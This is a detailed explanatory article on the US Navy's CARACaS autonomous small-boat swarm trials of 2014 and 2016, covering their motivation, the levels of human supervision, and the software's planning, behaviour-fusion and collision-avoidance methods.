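# The US Navy's CARACaS Boat Swarm Trials of 2014 and 2016

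## What did the Navy test, and why did it want boats that act together?

In August 2014, and again in September and October 2016, the US Navy sent groups of small uncrewed boats onto Virginia's tidal waters to show that they could work together under software control. The boats escorted a ship, surrounded a mock attacker, patrolled open water and trailed intruders. The software, CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing), comes in a kit with radar and cameras that technicians can fit to almost any small boat. Boats with the kit choose their own routes, keep clear of one another and share their sensor data with the group.

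The Office of Naval Research (ONR) in Arlington, Virginia, which has sponsored science for the Navy and the Marine Corps since 1946, paid for the trials. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's laboratory in California for robotic spacecraft, developed CARACaS. ONR officials told reporters in 2014 that some components came from NASA's Mars rover programmes. According to JPL's *Autonomy and Situational Awareness for UMS*, a project page on unmanned maritime systems, earlier ONR funding had already made CARACaS the "autonomy backbone" of several such craft. The page also says that the Chief of Naval Research, the admiral who heads ONR, requested the 2014 exercise to show how mature the technology had become. That purpose matters when reading the results, because people who plan an exercise to show maturity have little reason to look for conditions in which the system fails.

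*The Future Is Now* (2014), the Office of Naval Research (ONR) press release on the first trial, describes CARACaS as "under development by ONR" and does not mention JPL. The 2016 release does not name JPL either, though JPL may be among the "other government organizations" that ONR thanked.

Over two weeks in August 2014, as many as 13 boats escorted a Navy ship on the James River and then swarmed around a simulated enemy vessel. ONR said the boats were under "either autonomous or remote control". Between 6 September and 3 October 2016, four boats patrolled a harbour-sized area of the lower Chesapeake Bay and divided the work of checking vessels that entered it. The 2016 dates and number of boats come from Inside Defense, a trade publication.

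The 2014 trial was on the James River, and the 2016 trial was in the Chesapeake Bay. The two places are easy to confuse because the James empties into the southern end of the bay and both trials are called "swarm". *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016), the Office of Naval Research (ONR) release on the second trial, also mentions the river, but only to recall the first trial. ONR dated the second trial to October and Defense Daily to September, while Inside Defense gave a longer span that covers both months.

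### Crews, straits and USS Cole

The Navy wanted uncrewed boats partly because guarding a ship or harbour mouth with small boats takes a lot of sailors, most of whom spend most of their time watching when little is happening. Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then Chief of Naval Research, told reporters on 30 September 2014 that a small patrol craft needs a crew of three or four, while one sailor could monitor a CARACaS boat remotely. Robert Brizzolara, ONR's programme manager, put more stress on the danger to sailors than on the number needed. Somebody has to inspect a suspicious vessel, and if it opens fire on an uncrewed boat, nobody gets hurt. The Navy also already owned plenty of suitable small boats, and Klunder put the price of each system at a couple of thousand dollars.

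A single uncrewed boat would not help an escorted ship very much. It can cover one side, and it leaves a gap when it goes to inspect an unknown vessel. A group of boats that share information can send one to inspect while the others stay in place, or approach an attacker from several directions at once. Each of the two trials tested one of these abilities.

ONR had cheap attackers in mind, which WorkBoat's *Swarming boats protect Navy ships* describes as low-tech small attack boats with people aboard. In 2014 the Navy simulated passage through a strait, which The Christian Science Monitor's *US Navy unveils fleet of unmanned patrol boats* compares to the routine transit of US warships through the Strait of Hormuz. Those waters had worried the Navy for decades. Cox (2020), in *Attack on USS Cole (DDG-67)*, recalls that by 2000 Iranian missile boats and Revolutionary Guard speedboats often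 ran within close visual range of American ships, sometimes provocatively. Because boats came this close without attacking, a crew that saw a fast boat nearby learned very little about what the people in it intended.

ONR's publicity, though, led with an attack by a single boat. On 12 October 2000, while the destroyer USS Cole was refuelling in Aden harbour, Yemen, two al-Qaeda men brought a small boat against her port side and set off a bomb, killing 17 sailors. ONR gave the number of injured as 39. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Cole (DDG-67)* puts the official figure at 37. It attributes the higher published counts to the inclusion of sailors whom the Navy evacuated for conditions the blast did not directly cause, or whose injuries fell below the threshold for a Purple Heart.

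Klunder told the reporters that he had "no doubt" the technology could have prevented the attack on Cole fourteen years earlier. In the press release five days later, he said that uncrewed boats supporting Cole "could have stopped that attack long before it got close". The 2014 exercise did not test this claim. The boats on the James escorted a ship through a simulated strait, and the intruder played an enemy.

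For Klunder to be right, the boats would have had to be in Aden. Cole was sailing alone. *Terrorist Attack on USS Cole*, a report for Congress by Perl and O'Rourke (2001), cites Defense Department testimony that the ship was on a 3,300-mile passage from the Mediterranean to the Persian Gulf, with a brief stop for fuel. Any escort would have had to travel with it or wait in a foreign port.

Then a person or software would have had to identify the right boat, which is much harder. The crew thought the boat was coming to collect the rubbish, according to CRN's *USS Cole Commander Addresses XChange Government Conference*, an account of a talk by the ship's captain, Commander Kirk Lippold. In The Washington Post's *Sentries on Cole could not have fired*, for which reporters interviewed about 20 of the crew a month after the bombing, sailors described a boat that approached with no outward sign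 of hostility. It may have tried to tie up at the stern first, then moved to the side when the crew ordered it away. If so, the attackers had already got past one challenge by roughly following the crew's order. James Parlier, the ship's senior enlisted sailor, told Collins (2017), in *Returning to USS Cole*, that even at a higher state of alert "there's no way we would have found the explosives in that boat".

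Past experience would also have misled a cautious observer. Cox counts 27 US Navy ships that had refueled at Aden before Cole without being attacked. Al-Qaeda had tried once to attack a ship there, USS The Sullivans in January 2000, but the overloaded boat got stuck in the mud, and nobody in the United States learned of the attempt until after the Cole bombing.

In Klunder's defence, a ring of uncrewed boats does not need to recognise a bomber if it stops everyone. The bomber then either turns back or blows up an uncrewed boat some distance from the ship. That might well work on the open sea, but a ship in port needs visitors. The Los Angeles Times' *Cole Probe Raises Security Questions* describes harbour boats coming out to handle Cole's mooring lines and take away her garbage. The security rules already called for identifying and inspecting such boats and keeping unauthorised ones away.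 To let the garbage boat through, the ring would have to distinguish it from other boats.

Official judgements differ on whether better protection would have stopped the attack on the USS Cole. Admiral Robert Natter, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, concluded that even perfect use of the protective measures in force would not have prevented or deterred the bombing, and the Navy's leaders agreed, according to the Department of Defense's *Navy Announces Results of its Investigation on USS Cole* (2001). The investigation under him had been less sure. It found that the crew had skipped some 30 of 62 planned measures and that at least 11 of these might have prevented the attack or reduced the harm, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tragedy Update* (2001). The 11 included identifying small craft as they approached and having fire hoses ready for any that did not identify themselves. If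 Natter was right, the crew lacked a reason to suspect that particular boat, and robot boats with no better reason would have let it pass. But a few alert sailors with hoses might have been enough if the investigators were right, which is at least as good a reason for better sentries as for a swarm.

Petty Officer John Washak, who manned a machine gun on Cole after the blast, told The Washington Post that a sailor who had fired after seeing something wrong would probably have faced a court martial.

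### Remote control, in the loop and on the loop

Whether people or software make that judgement is a separate question from whether it is good. Accounts of the trials use three expressions for the human role. Suppose one uncrewed boat is on patrol and an unidentified motorboat appears half a mile away.

Under remote control, a sailor elsewhere steers the boat using its camera picture, so it approaches the motorboat only if the sailor steers it there. With a human in the loop, the software detects the motorboat and steers, but it must wait for the sailor's approval at some decision, such as whether to go closer. If the sailor doesn't answer, the boat doesn't approach. With a human on the loop, the software makes that decision too. The sailor follows the boat on a screen and can call it back, but if the sailor stays silent or is busy with another boat, it approaches anyway.

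To understand a description of the trials, it helps to ask what would have happened if the person had done nothing. The answer can differ between decisions on the same boat, because a boat may approach an unknown vessel without permission but need a sailor's approval to fire. In 2014 Klunder said the operator was "on the loop" while the boats manoeuvred, but that there was "a human in the loop" for destroying a threat. Confusingly, he also used "in the loop" for a person who directs every movement of the boat from afar, which is remote control.

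The same phrase appears in JPL's *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016* (2016), the text accompanying a video of the second trial, which credits the software with recognising for itself which tasks needed doing, "eliminating the need for an operator in the loop". This could easily be misread as meaning that nobody was supervising the boats. ONR described the boats in the same trial as patrolling "with only remote human supervision", and they sent status updates to a human supervisor. The two statements are consistent if the supervisor was on the loop.

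Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which sets American policy on autonomous weapons, also focuses on the operator's role. It classifies weapon systems mainly by what the human operator does in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. The directive's categories are of limited help with the motorboat, since inspecting an unknown vessel comes well before anyone selects a target.

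### Who reported the trials

Most of what the public knows comes from people who built CARACaS or paid for it. ONR's two press releases are reliable for what ONR wanted on record, including the places, the tasks, and commitments such as the rule that a sailor must initiate any weapons fire. They don't give the number of failures, the sea conditions or how often a supervisor stepped in. In 2014 ONR wrote, in its own voice, that the boats' sensors and software enabled swarming, "giving naval warfighters a decisive edge". In 2016 the same sentence appears in quotation marks as a remark by Commander Luis Molina of ONR. The press office evidently reused the text, so such a quotation is poor evidence of what an officer saw on the water.

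At a September 2014 briefing where reporters could ask questions, officials gave details that ONR left out of its release, such as the kill switch on each boat and the nine months it took to put the demonstration together. Brizzolara spoke to reporters again on 14 December 2016, and Defense Daily reported his description of how one boat took on the job of trailing the first intruder. These are still officials' recollections of their own project, relayed by reporters.

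Photo captions are sometimes more useful than press releases because they tie a particular boat to a particular day. One published by the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) describes a 27-foot harbour security boat that "operates autonomously" on 12 August 2014. Another, carried by NDU Press, describes four "remotely operated" target boats moving to blocking positions the next day. That wording may not show how the boats were controlled during the trial, since the Navy normally drives target boats by remote control and the caption writer may only have been naming the type.

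The engineers' papers give the most detail. *CARACaS Multi-Agent Maritime Autonomy for Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in Anaheim, describes the 2016 software. Wolf and colleagues also described how the autonomy performed during the event. Such papers are the best source on how the software was meant to choose between tasks, but the developers were evaluating their own work when they reported how well it chose.

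News coverage adds little independent evidence and sometimes exaggerates. Hsu (2014), in *U.S. Navy Tests Robot Boat Swarm to Overwhelm Enemies*, wrote that the boats on the James River operated "without any direct human control", although ONR had said that the 13 boats ran under autonomous or remote control. Motherboard compared the 2016 boats to "autonomous individuals within a larger robotic collective". Neither the Navy nor JPL appears to have released the mission logs, so outsiders cannot count how many times a person took over.

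## How does CARACaS decide what a boat does and where it steers?

CARACaS uses four parts to run a boat. A perception engine turns radar and camera data into a list of nearby objects, which goes into a world model, the software's stored description of the boat and its surroundings. A planning engine works out which jobs the boat should do and in what order, and a behaviour engine turns the current job into movement. Terrance Huntsberger and three JPL colleagues described this design in the October 2008 issue of Tech Briefs, a magazine in which NASA advertises inventions for companies to license.

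CARACaS separates planning from behaviour because they deal with different timescales. Working out whether a boat has enough fuel to visit three more places can take a few seconds and requires looking about an hour ahead. Dodging a motorboat that has just turned towards the boat has to happen at once, regardless of fuel. JPL's *USSV Autonomy for Littoral Combat Ship Missions*, a project page on uncrewed boats for the Navy's small coastal warships, describes CARACaS as a hybrid of low-level control and high-level reasoning.

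The perception engine supplies the position, speed and direction of travel of each contact, meaning any other vessel that the sensors have detected. Boats in a group share this information, and Robert Brizzolara of ONR explained in CIO's *Navy building robotic weaponized boats* that each boat also sends the others its own position, speed and actions. A boat's world model can therefore include a vessel that its own sensors cannot detect. CIO reported in 2014 that one of the researchers' biggest problems was making sure that all the boats worked from the same information.

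Most of the published detail on these parts dates from before the 2014 trial, and nobody appears to have released a description of the exact version that ran on the James River. According to the Office of Naval Research, the engineers added a good deal after that trial, including a way for several boats to divide up tasks. Wolf and colleagues present the 2016 software as an extension of CARACaS. The papers below therefore describe the earlier software that the trial software was based on. Some of its numbers, and perhaps whole modules, may have changed before the boats reached Virginia.

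### The Mars connection

Brizzolara told CIO that the work began in 2004 to get software to drive a single boat, and that his team started from control technology NASA had developed for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. A later JPL patent supports the 2004 date, since it cites a joint research agreement with a Navy warfare centre from that year. Brizzolara began developing group operations only in 2007 or 2008.

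The 2008 description names neither rover. It traces the behaviour engine to CAMPOUT, which JPL developed for teams of robots that might one day build an outpost on Mars, and the planning engine to CASPER, which JPL conceived for spacecraft that have to replan far from Earth. Both came out of space research, so "Mars rover technology" is fair shorthand, but it shouldn't be taken to mean that the boats ran software already proven on Mars.

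JPL's *Autonomy and Perception for Uncrewed Sea Surface Vehicles* recommends boats as an analogue for future rovers, because both work in unstructured surroundings, rely on their own sensors and get only occasional instructions from distant people. Boats have to react faster, though. A rover that meets something puzzling can usually stop and wait for advice, while a boat that stops still has other boats coming at it. Brizzolara said the boat's control system had to respond "much, much more quickly", and that his team had developed a much faster route planner that worked close to real time.

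### How the planning engine repairs a plan

CASPER stands for Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning. JPL developed it because conventional spacecraft planners were slow. Such a planner takes a set of goals, produces a plan for a long period and then stops until the next period. One that flew on NASA's Deep Space One probe took about four hours to plan three days. If a piece of equipment fails ten minutes into the plan, the spacecraft may have to wait in a safe mode until a new plan is ready.

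CASPER always has a plan and updates it continuously, as Tech Briefs' *Software for Continuous Replanning During Execution* describes. The software takes in any change in the goals or the vehicle's state, projects the effects through the rest of the plan, and looks for conflicts, such as two activities that need the same battery power. If it finds one, it changes the plan locally to remove it. The cycle then repeats.

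As an invented example, suppose a patrol boat has 100 litres of fuel and must return with at least 10. It plans to visit buoys A, B and C and then return. The four legs should use 20, 25, 30 and 15 litres, leaving exactly 10. A headwind raises the first leg to 30 litres, so the boat has 70 litres left at A and needs all 70 to finish the plan. The software detects this at A, before the boat would start using its reserve on the last leg. It removes the visit to C and sends the boat home directly from B, which takes 20 litres. It then projects the new plan forward, finds that the boat will return with 25 litres, and stops repairing.

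The software did not go back and reconsider buoy B. The 2008 description calls this approach "most-committed" and local, meaning that the software keeps a complete plan and changes the part that has gone wrong, without storing earlier versions to return to. This is fast, but a local repair can produce a workable plan when a better one exists, perhaps one that visits C and skips B. The surplus of 15 litres in the example would also go unused unless something prompted the software to use it. Daniel Gaines, who co-wrote the 2008 description, addressed the problem of unused resources in a planner for mine-sweeping, which Tech Briefs (2010) describes. It projects updates forward in the same way, and if it finds spare resources it can add another region to sweep.

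Replanning while a vehicle is moving might change an activity that has already started. To prevent this, CASPER commits to every activity due to begin within the next few seconds and may not change it after that. It plans the distant future only in outline and fills in the detail as the time approaches, since a detailed plan for three hours ahead will probably need changing.

Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000), in *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, tested CASPER on a simulated comet lander mission of about 80 hours. Drilling times, power use and data rates varied at random, and each of the lander's two ovens had a 50% chance of failing. In an average run, the simulator updated the plan 18,000 times, and only 86 of the updates caused a conflict that needed repair. CASPER took an average of 1.1 seconds to produce a conflict-free plan, while software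 that replanned from scratch took 20 seconds. CASPER issued an average of 2.4 invalid commands, compared with 18 for replanning from scratch and 55 for a fixed plan.

The counts of completed science goals are less consistent. The summary table lists 20.1 for CASPER and 6.7 for the start-again software, but the start-again figures in the two detailed tables behind it average 13.7, so 6.7 looks like a misprint. CASPER would then have completed about 1.5 times as many goals, rather than three times as many. One of the detailed tables also lists an average of 24.7 completed goals for CASPER, although the researchers had originally submitted 24. The repair-speed result is more reliable and matters more for a boat.

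The lander had no traffic around it and no one trying to evade it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well CASPER would plan a patrol. JPL kept developing CASPER, and Tech Briefs later reported a version 2.0. JPL's *UUV Dynamic High Level Planner*, a page on an ONR-funded underwater vehicle project, also names CASPER as CARACaS's planning engine.

In the 2008 design, CASPER is given mission goals and chooses activities that satisfy as many of them as possible within resource limits and operating rules. Whoever supplies the goals therefore decides much of what the boat will do. The 2008 design does not establish how far the software took over setting goals in 2016, when it divided tasks among four boats.

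### How the behaviour engine combines preferences

CARACaS's behaviour engine comes from CAMPOUT, a control architecture for several robots working closely together. In *CAMPOUT* (2003), Huntsberger, Pirjanian and colleagues report using it to make two prototype rovers pick up a long container and carry it over natural ground. Carrying the container took about 20 behaviours. They also used it to lower a robot down a cliff with help from other robots.

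A behaviour is a small controller with one purpose, such as staying beside a ship or avoiding rocks. It uses sensor data to score each possible action from 0 (least desirable) to 1 (most desirable). The programmer chooses how it calculates the scores. The Tech Briefs account of CAMPOUT lists look-up tables, neural networks and expert systems among the options.

CAMPOUT supports two ways of choosing an action when behaviours favour different ones. In arbitration, one behaviour takes control and the others have no effect until the next round. In command fusion, every behaviour's scores count towards the choice. In the 2008 description of CARACaS, all the behaviours contribute at the same time.

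Suppose a boat has to choose between three headings. One behaviour keeps it in position beside a ship, and another keeps it away from a hazard almost straight ahead.

| Heading | Station-keeping score | Hazard-avoidance score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 20° | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 40° | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Under arbitration, the boat takes heading 0° if station-keeping is in control and 40° if hazard avoidance is. Under fusion with equal weights, it takes 20°, which both behaviours rate fairly highly although neither ranks it first. This heading keeps the boat roughly on station and gives the hazard some room.

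The boat's heading depends on the weights. It takes 20° only while hazard avoidance carries between 30% and about 71% of the total weight. Above that range it turns to 40°. Below 30% it takes 0°, straight towards the hazard, even though the hazard-avoidance behaviour scored that heading at only 0.1. Whoever sets the weights decides in advance how much danger to accept for the sake of the boat's position.

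CARACaS used a more elaborate method related to this weighted sum, which JPL based on multi-objective decision theory, the study of choices that serve several aims at once. It looked for an action that was good enough for all the aims, because searching every possible action for the best one would have taken too long. According to JPL's summary, the software could also adjust the weights and preferences as conditions changed.

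JPL claimed that the behaviour engine was guaranteed to perform predictably, as well as being flexible. Its engineers assembled behaviours with a process algebra, a mathematical notation for programs that run at the same time, to form what the 2008 description calls a "formally correct kernel of behaviors". The guarantee covers how the pieces of software fit together, but it can't cover a radar that misses a boat, or weights that suit a calm day and not a rough one. A harbour patrol would have most reason to fear those failures, and only tests on the water could reveal them.

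The CAMPOUT engineers regarded a team of robots as a larger set of behaviours running on different machines, so the methods for combining scores on one robot also apply to a team. A controller on one robot can use the sensors of another. This suits escort work, in which a boat on the left of a ship may have to move because of something that only the boat on the right has detected.

### Ruling out collisions

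JPL's steering method first excludes the velocities that would lead to a collision, then looks for the best of the rest. This prevents collisions better than summing scores, which can let a strong enough preference for something else outweigh safety. *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles* (Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues, 2011) describes how the method works inside CARACaS. The paper does not mention CAMPOUT, so it is unclear how the steering module shared the work with the behaviour engine of 2008.

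The software receives a nearby waypoint, a preferred speed and a list of hazards. For each hazard it computes a velocity obstacle, the set of our boat's velocities that would lead to a collision if neither vessel changed course or speed. To find out whether a particular velocity belongs to the set, subtract the contact's velocity from it. The result is our boat's motion as a person on the contact would see it. Next, enlarge the contact by the size of our boat, so that our boat can count as a single point. Then draw a line from that point in the direction of the relative motion. If the line hits the enlarged contact, the velocity is unsafe. For a boat A and an obstacle B, the definition is

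VO = { v_A : λ(p_A, v_A − v_B) ∩ (B ⊕ −A) ≠ ∅ }

where p stands for position and v for velocity, λ(p, v) is the line that starts at p and runs in the direction v, and B ⊕ −A is the obstacle enlarged by the shape of the boat. The formula collects every v_A for which the line and the enlarged obstacle meet. In a diagram of velocities the unsafe set has the shape of a cone, and each further contact adds another cone.

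With a velocity obstacle, one check covers all future moments, so the software doesn't have to predict where every vessel will be in one second, two seconds and so on, and check each moment for a collision. The method therefore suits a small onboard computer. The engineers' machine compared 4,096 candidate velocities, on a 32-by-128 grid, in about a thousandth of a second.

The sensors never measure a contact's speed exactly, and the contact may change speed. Kuwata and colleagues therefore add a margin around the cone, wide enough to cover the range of speeds the contact might have. The software may not choose a velocity inside the cone. It may choose one in the margin, but it penalizes that choice.

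### Which way to turn

A boat must follow traffic rules as well as avoid collisions, because other drivers expect it to. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS) date from 1972, and Kuwata and colleagues handle three of the situations they cover. When two vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side gives way. When two vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard. A vessel that overtakes another must keep clear of it. The rules don't specify a side for overtaking, but the custom is to pass on the right.

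The software enforces these rules with one restriction. If a contact is crossing from the right, coming head-on or being overtaken, the software forbids any velocity that would take our boat past it with the contact on our boat's right. This stops our boat from cutting across the bow of a vessel crossing from the right. If the contact is crossing from the left, COLREGS require the other driver to give way, and the software adds no restriction. The velocity obstacle always applies, because the other driver may break the rules.

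The software has to recognise the situation before it can apply a rule. It first computes the closest point of approach, the moment when the two vessels will be nearest each other if both hold course and speed. It considers COLREGS only if that moment is soon and the distance will be small. It then compares the vessels' headings and positions with thresholds that JPL tuned in simulation and at sea with help from boat drivers.

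A crossing case shows the arithmetic. Our boat is at (0, 0) metres and heads north at 10 metres per second, about 19 knots. A contact is at (300, 300) and heads west at the same speed. Write r for the contact's position relative to ours and w for its relative velocity. The time to the closest approach is

t = −(r · w) / |w|²

Here r is (300, 300) and w is (−10, −10), so r · w is −6,000 and |w|² is 200. The formula gives 30 seconds, when both boats are at (0, 300) and collide. The copy of the paper on JPL's website lacks the minus sign in the formula, probably because of a misprint. Without it, the answer would be −30 seconds. The software considers COLREGS only for times of zero or more, so it would ignore the rules whenever a vessel was approaching.

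If our boat slows to 5 metres per second, w is (−10, −5), r · w is −4,500 and |w|² is 125, so the closest approach comes after 36 seconds. By then our boat is at (0, 180) and the contact is at (−60, 300), about 134 metres away. The contact has already crossed ahead, so our boat passes astern of it, as a vessel that gives way should.

Our boat could also keep its speed and turn 20 degrees to the right, which would make it miss the contact by about 74 metres. Turning 20 degrees to the left would give the same distance. The velocity obstacle alone doesn't favour either turn, but the COLREGS restriction rules out the left turn because it would take our boat across the contact's bow.

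Several safe velocities usually remain, and the software picks the one with the lowest cost:

J = w_τ / τ + w_v ‖v_ref − v‖

The first term grows as τ, the time to a collision, gets shorter. The second grows as the velocity v departs from v_ref, the velocity that would take the boat to its goal. The constants w_τ and w_v weight the two terms, and the engineers can penalise changes of speed and direction differently. In the crossing case, suppose that the boats must stay 50 metres apart, that both kinds of change are penalised equally, and that there is no margin for uncertain speed. The permitted choice with the lowest total is then to slow from 10 to about 8.8 metres per second and turn about 7 degrees to the right.

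The driver of the other boat might not notice such a small change, and a driver who can't tell what an uncrewed boat is doing may respond unhelpfully. Sensor noise makes this worse, since a contact near a threshold can seem to be crossing one second and not the next. Kuwata and colleagues therefore make the software keep applying a rule for a set number of steps after the contact last met its conditions. This stops the boat from switching back and forth and makes its manoeuvre last long enough for other drivers to see.

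The software repeats the whole calculation once a second and sends a new speed and heading to the boat's controls. No person approves these commands, so the operator is on the loop for steering.

### What the method leaves out

The calculation assumes that every contact will hold its course and speed. Replanning each second corrects for this well in ordinary traffic, because boats seldom change direction much in a second. An attacker who weaves on purpose is harder to handle. In the crossing example, the distance between the boats shrinks by about 14 metres every second, so a sharp turn at close range leaves time for only a few rounds of replanning.

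The 2011 perception software could not detect which way a boat was pointing, so it inferred the boat's heading from its movement. This is unreliable when the boat is barely moving and waves are pushing it about, so below a certain speed the software dropped the COLREGS restrictions and treated the contact as a stationary obstacle.

The engineers also assumed that all traffic consisted of power-driven vessels of roughly the same kind. Sailing boats and vessels in various special situations have different priorities under the rules. JPL has since worked on machine learning that recognises vessel types for this purpose, which is a different task from judging whether a vessel is suspicious. JPL implemented the international rules, but US inland waters, including the James River, have their own.

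Another JPL page, *Autonomous Perception and Hazard Avoidance for Navy USVs*, lists other complications the planning has to handle, including a boat towing a sensor array, a boat with something broken, and an intermittent radio link to the operator. Kuwata and colleagues' paper covers none of these.

### Tests on the water

JPL's first reported tests used one uncrewed boat, the Powervent, and a crewed 11-metre inflatable that acted as traffic. The boats ran at 5 to 12 knots. In one head-on run, the inflatable's driver held course instead of turning right as the rules required. The Powervent turned right anyway, though Kuwata and colleagues acknowledge that passing on the left would have been shorter. In another head-on run, the Powervent passed on the left because its waypoint was on that side and the other boat was still far enough away.

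In one run, a boat crossed from the Powervent's left and its driver failed to give way as COLREGS required. Because the duty was on that driver, the software had no COLREGS restriction to apply. The velocity obstacle still ruled out velocities that would lead to a collision, and the Powervent made an emergency manoeuvre when the two boats came close.

Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues (2014) describe later tests in a patent, *Target trailing with safe navigation with colregs for maritime autonomous surface vehicles*. An uncrewed boat headed for a waypoint about 1,000 metres away at 8 knots while a 12-metre craft and two 7-metre inflatables got in its way. In one run it overtook one boat, met a second head-on and gave way to a third coming from the right. It avoided them all using only its stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views of the same scene.

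The patent describes errors in the camera system. Twice, the 12-metre boat was plainly visible in the picture before the tracking software registered it. On the last stretch of one run, the uncrewed boat wandered slightly because the tracker mistook a vessel the boat had just overtaken for an oncoming one. The engineers suggested adding side-facing cameras. The steering method can avoid only the contacts on its list, so a late or mistaken detection can make the boat steer badly.

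Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues wrote in *Safe Maritime Autonomous Navigation With COLREGS, Using Velocity Obstacles* (2014), the journal version of the work, that they believed these were the first on-water demonstrations of autonomous COLREGS manoeuvres "without explicit intervehicle communication". A boat's task is much easier when other boats radio their positions than when it must find them with its own sensors. A patrolling group has to handle both cases, since its members can exchange positions but an intruder won't send its own.

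The engineers chose which demonstration runs to describe, and they give no failure rate or number of attempts. The runs are good evidence that the method could handle several vessels at modest speeds, but much weaker evidence of how often it would fail or how it would perform at the higher speeds needed to intercept an attacker. Brizzolara would not tell CIO how fast the swarm boats went.

Huntsberger and Woodward (2011) also report on-water tests of CARACaS aboard Navy test craft in *Intelligent autonomy for unmanned surface and underwater vehicles*, as part of a broader argument for letting unmanned vehicles make decisions that human operators would otherwise make.

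### Following a vessel that moves

To trail another vessel, a boat must follow a moving goal as well as avoid collisions. JPL uses two planners for this. A strategic planner predicts where the boat should be at particular moments to keep the target in view, and sets waypoints with arrival times. A local planner, which is the steering method already described, gets the boat to each waypoint while avoiding collisions. The patent treats avoiding collisions as mandatory and following COLREGS as desirable "but not as critical".

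Tech Briefs' *Target Trailing With Safe Navigation for Maritime Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2013) describes a JPL planner designed with submarines in mind, although it could trail any moving vessel. Submarines are hard to trail because they can pass beneath traffic that the boat has to go around. The boat's sonar also faces only forwards, so the boat must stay behind its target and keep pointing at it. If the next waypoint would make the boat turn away, the planner skips that waypoint and waits for the submarine to pass in front again.

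The tests used a real Powervent and a simulated submarine steered by a person. The person tried sudden changes of speed, tight turns and a full circle, and took the submarine under a buoy twice, but could not shake off the boat. JPL assumed that the boat would always be at least slightly faster and more agile than its target, which favoured the boat. If the boat lost contact, a separate system would supply a route for finding the target again.

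Kuwata and colleagues' patent also provides for an operator who can override the software's commands, either on board or remotely. A remote operator would follow events through the boat's cameras and data link.

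## What happened on the James River in August 2014, and how many boats were autonomous?

JPL's published tests of its steering method used one uncrewed boat at a time, with people driving the other vessels. On the James River, up to 13 uncrewed boats had to keep clear of one another and of the river's ordinary traffic. Klunder said nobody had used the technology with more than one or two boats before, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

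The Navy put the trial together in nine months, Klunder said in Defense One's *Navy puts autonomous 'swarmboats' into action*, so work would have started around November 2013. As Chief of Naval Research, he had presumably requested the exercise himself. The nine months covered assembling the demonstration but not creating the software, since Brizzolara's team had been working on group operations for about six years. Navy warfare centres, companies and universities took part, and the Coast Guard helped.

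Photo captions identify a 27-foot harbour security boat, a 7-metre and an 11-metre rigid inflatable, and a number of the Navy's target boats. The target boats already had remote-steering equipment, which may be why so many took part in a trial with so little time to prepare.

The trial took place in the first two weeks of August, according to ONR's description of its video, which the contracting news site GovCon Wire reproduced. The dated photographs are from 12, 13 and 14 August, the last days of that period, when the boats were off Newport News. ONR said nothing publicly about the trial until the end of September.

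### The escort and the interception

The Navy's captions, including NAVSEA's, refer to "escort, intercept and engage scenarios". The boats presumably ran these scenarios more than once over the two weeks. Officials described them to reporters as a single sequence of events, so the published account may combine events from different days.

The escorted ship, which the Navy calls a "high-value unit," was the researchers' own vessel, the Relentless. Tucker's *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* describes it moving down the river's deepest channel with 13 small boats around it. Klunder said the simulated strait could be Malacca as well as Hormuz, according to *US Navy to deploy robotic, armed patrol boats*, an Agence France-Presse report published by SBS.

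A helicopter crew then spotted a vessel playing the enemy. Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats* reports that the crew designated it a "contact of interest" for the boats to intercept. The helicopter signalled the boats directly, according to Government Technology's *Navy Debuts Unmanned Robotic Boats with New Swarm Capability*, which reprints a Stars and Stripes article. The Office of Naval Research left the helicopter out of its press release and wrote only that "a simulated enemy vessel was detected". Anyone who read only the release could easily think the boats had found the vessel themselves.

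After the alert, the boats picked up the vessel on their own radar and infrared sensors. According to SBS, eight of them left the Relentless and five stayed with her. The eight moved between it and the ship, then surrounded the enemy vessel. Tucker describes them as close enough together to block any escape, which would require them to be quite near the target. Eight boats spaced evenly around a target at a distance of 100 metres are about 77 metres apart, which leaves plenty of room for a speedboat to get through. At 30 metres, the gaps shrink to about 23 metres.

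The boats flashed lights and broadcast warnings through loudspeakers, but nobody fired, and the Relentless continued down the river. Klunder said the boats could leave the ship, encircle the threat, "set up a barrier" and let the ship proceed safely.

Reports differ on whether the enemy vessel moved. Tucker writes that it seemed to be moving too close to the ship, while Government Technology reports that it was a single vessel that stayed still throughout the exercise. The two accounts could describe different runs, or the vessel may have approached and then stopped. If it did stay still, intercepting it was much easier than intercepting a real attacker would be.

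In an invented example, the boats can travel at 15 metres per second (about 29 knots) and start beside the ship, 1,000 metres from the enemy. If the enemy stays still, the boats arrive in 67 seconds, and each only has to reach one fixed place in the ring. If the enemy flees at 10 metres per second, the boats gain only 5 metres each second and take 200 seconds to catch up. The boats with places on the far side then have to overtake the enemy, and the whole ring has to keep its shape while moving at the enemy's speed.

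An attacking enemy is harder still. If it heads for the ship at 10 metres per second, the boats meet it after 40 seconds, 600 metres from the ship. They then have one minute to turn round, catch up and get in front of it before it reaches the ship. Klunder said that a large enough group could stop several moving vessels, but the published accounts of the James River trial don't describe the boats doing this.

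### Counting the boats

ONR did not say in its release how many of the "as many as 13" boats were autonomous and how many were under remote control. The most useful clue is a photo caption in Defense One, which identifies eight high-speed maneuvering surface targets (HSMSTs) leading the way while five uncrewed surface vehicles (USVs) escort the Relentless. HSMSTs are the Navy's target boats, 8-metre rigid inflatables that play attackers in tests. They are also uncrewed, but the caption uses "USV" only for the other five boats.

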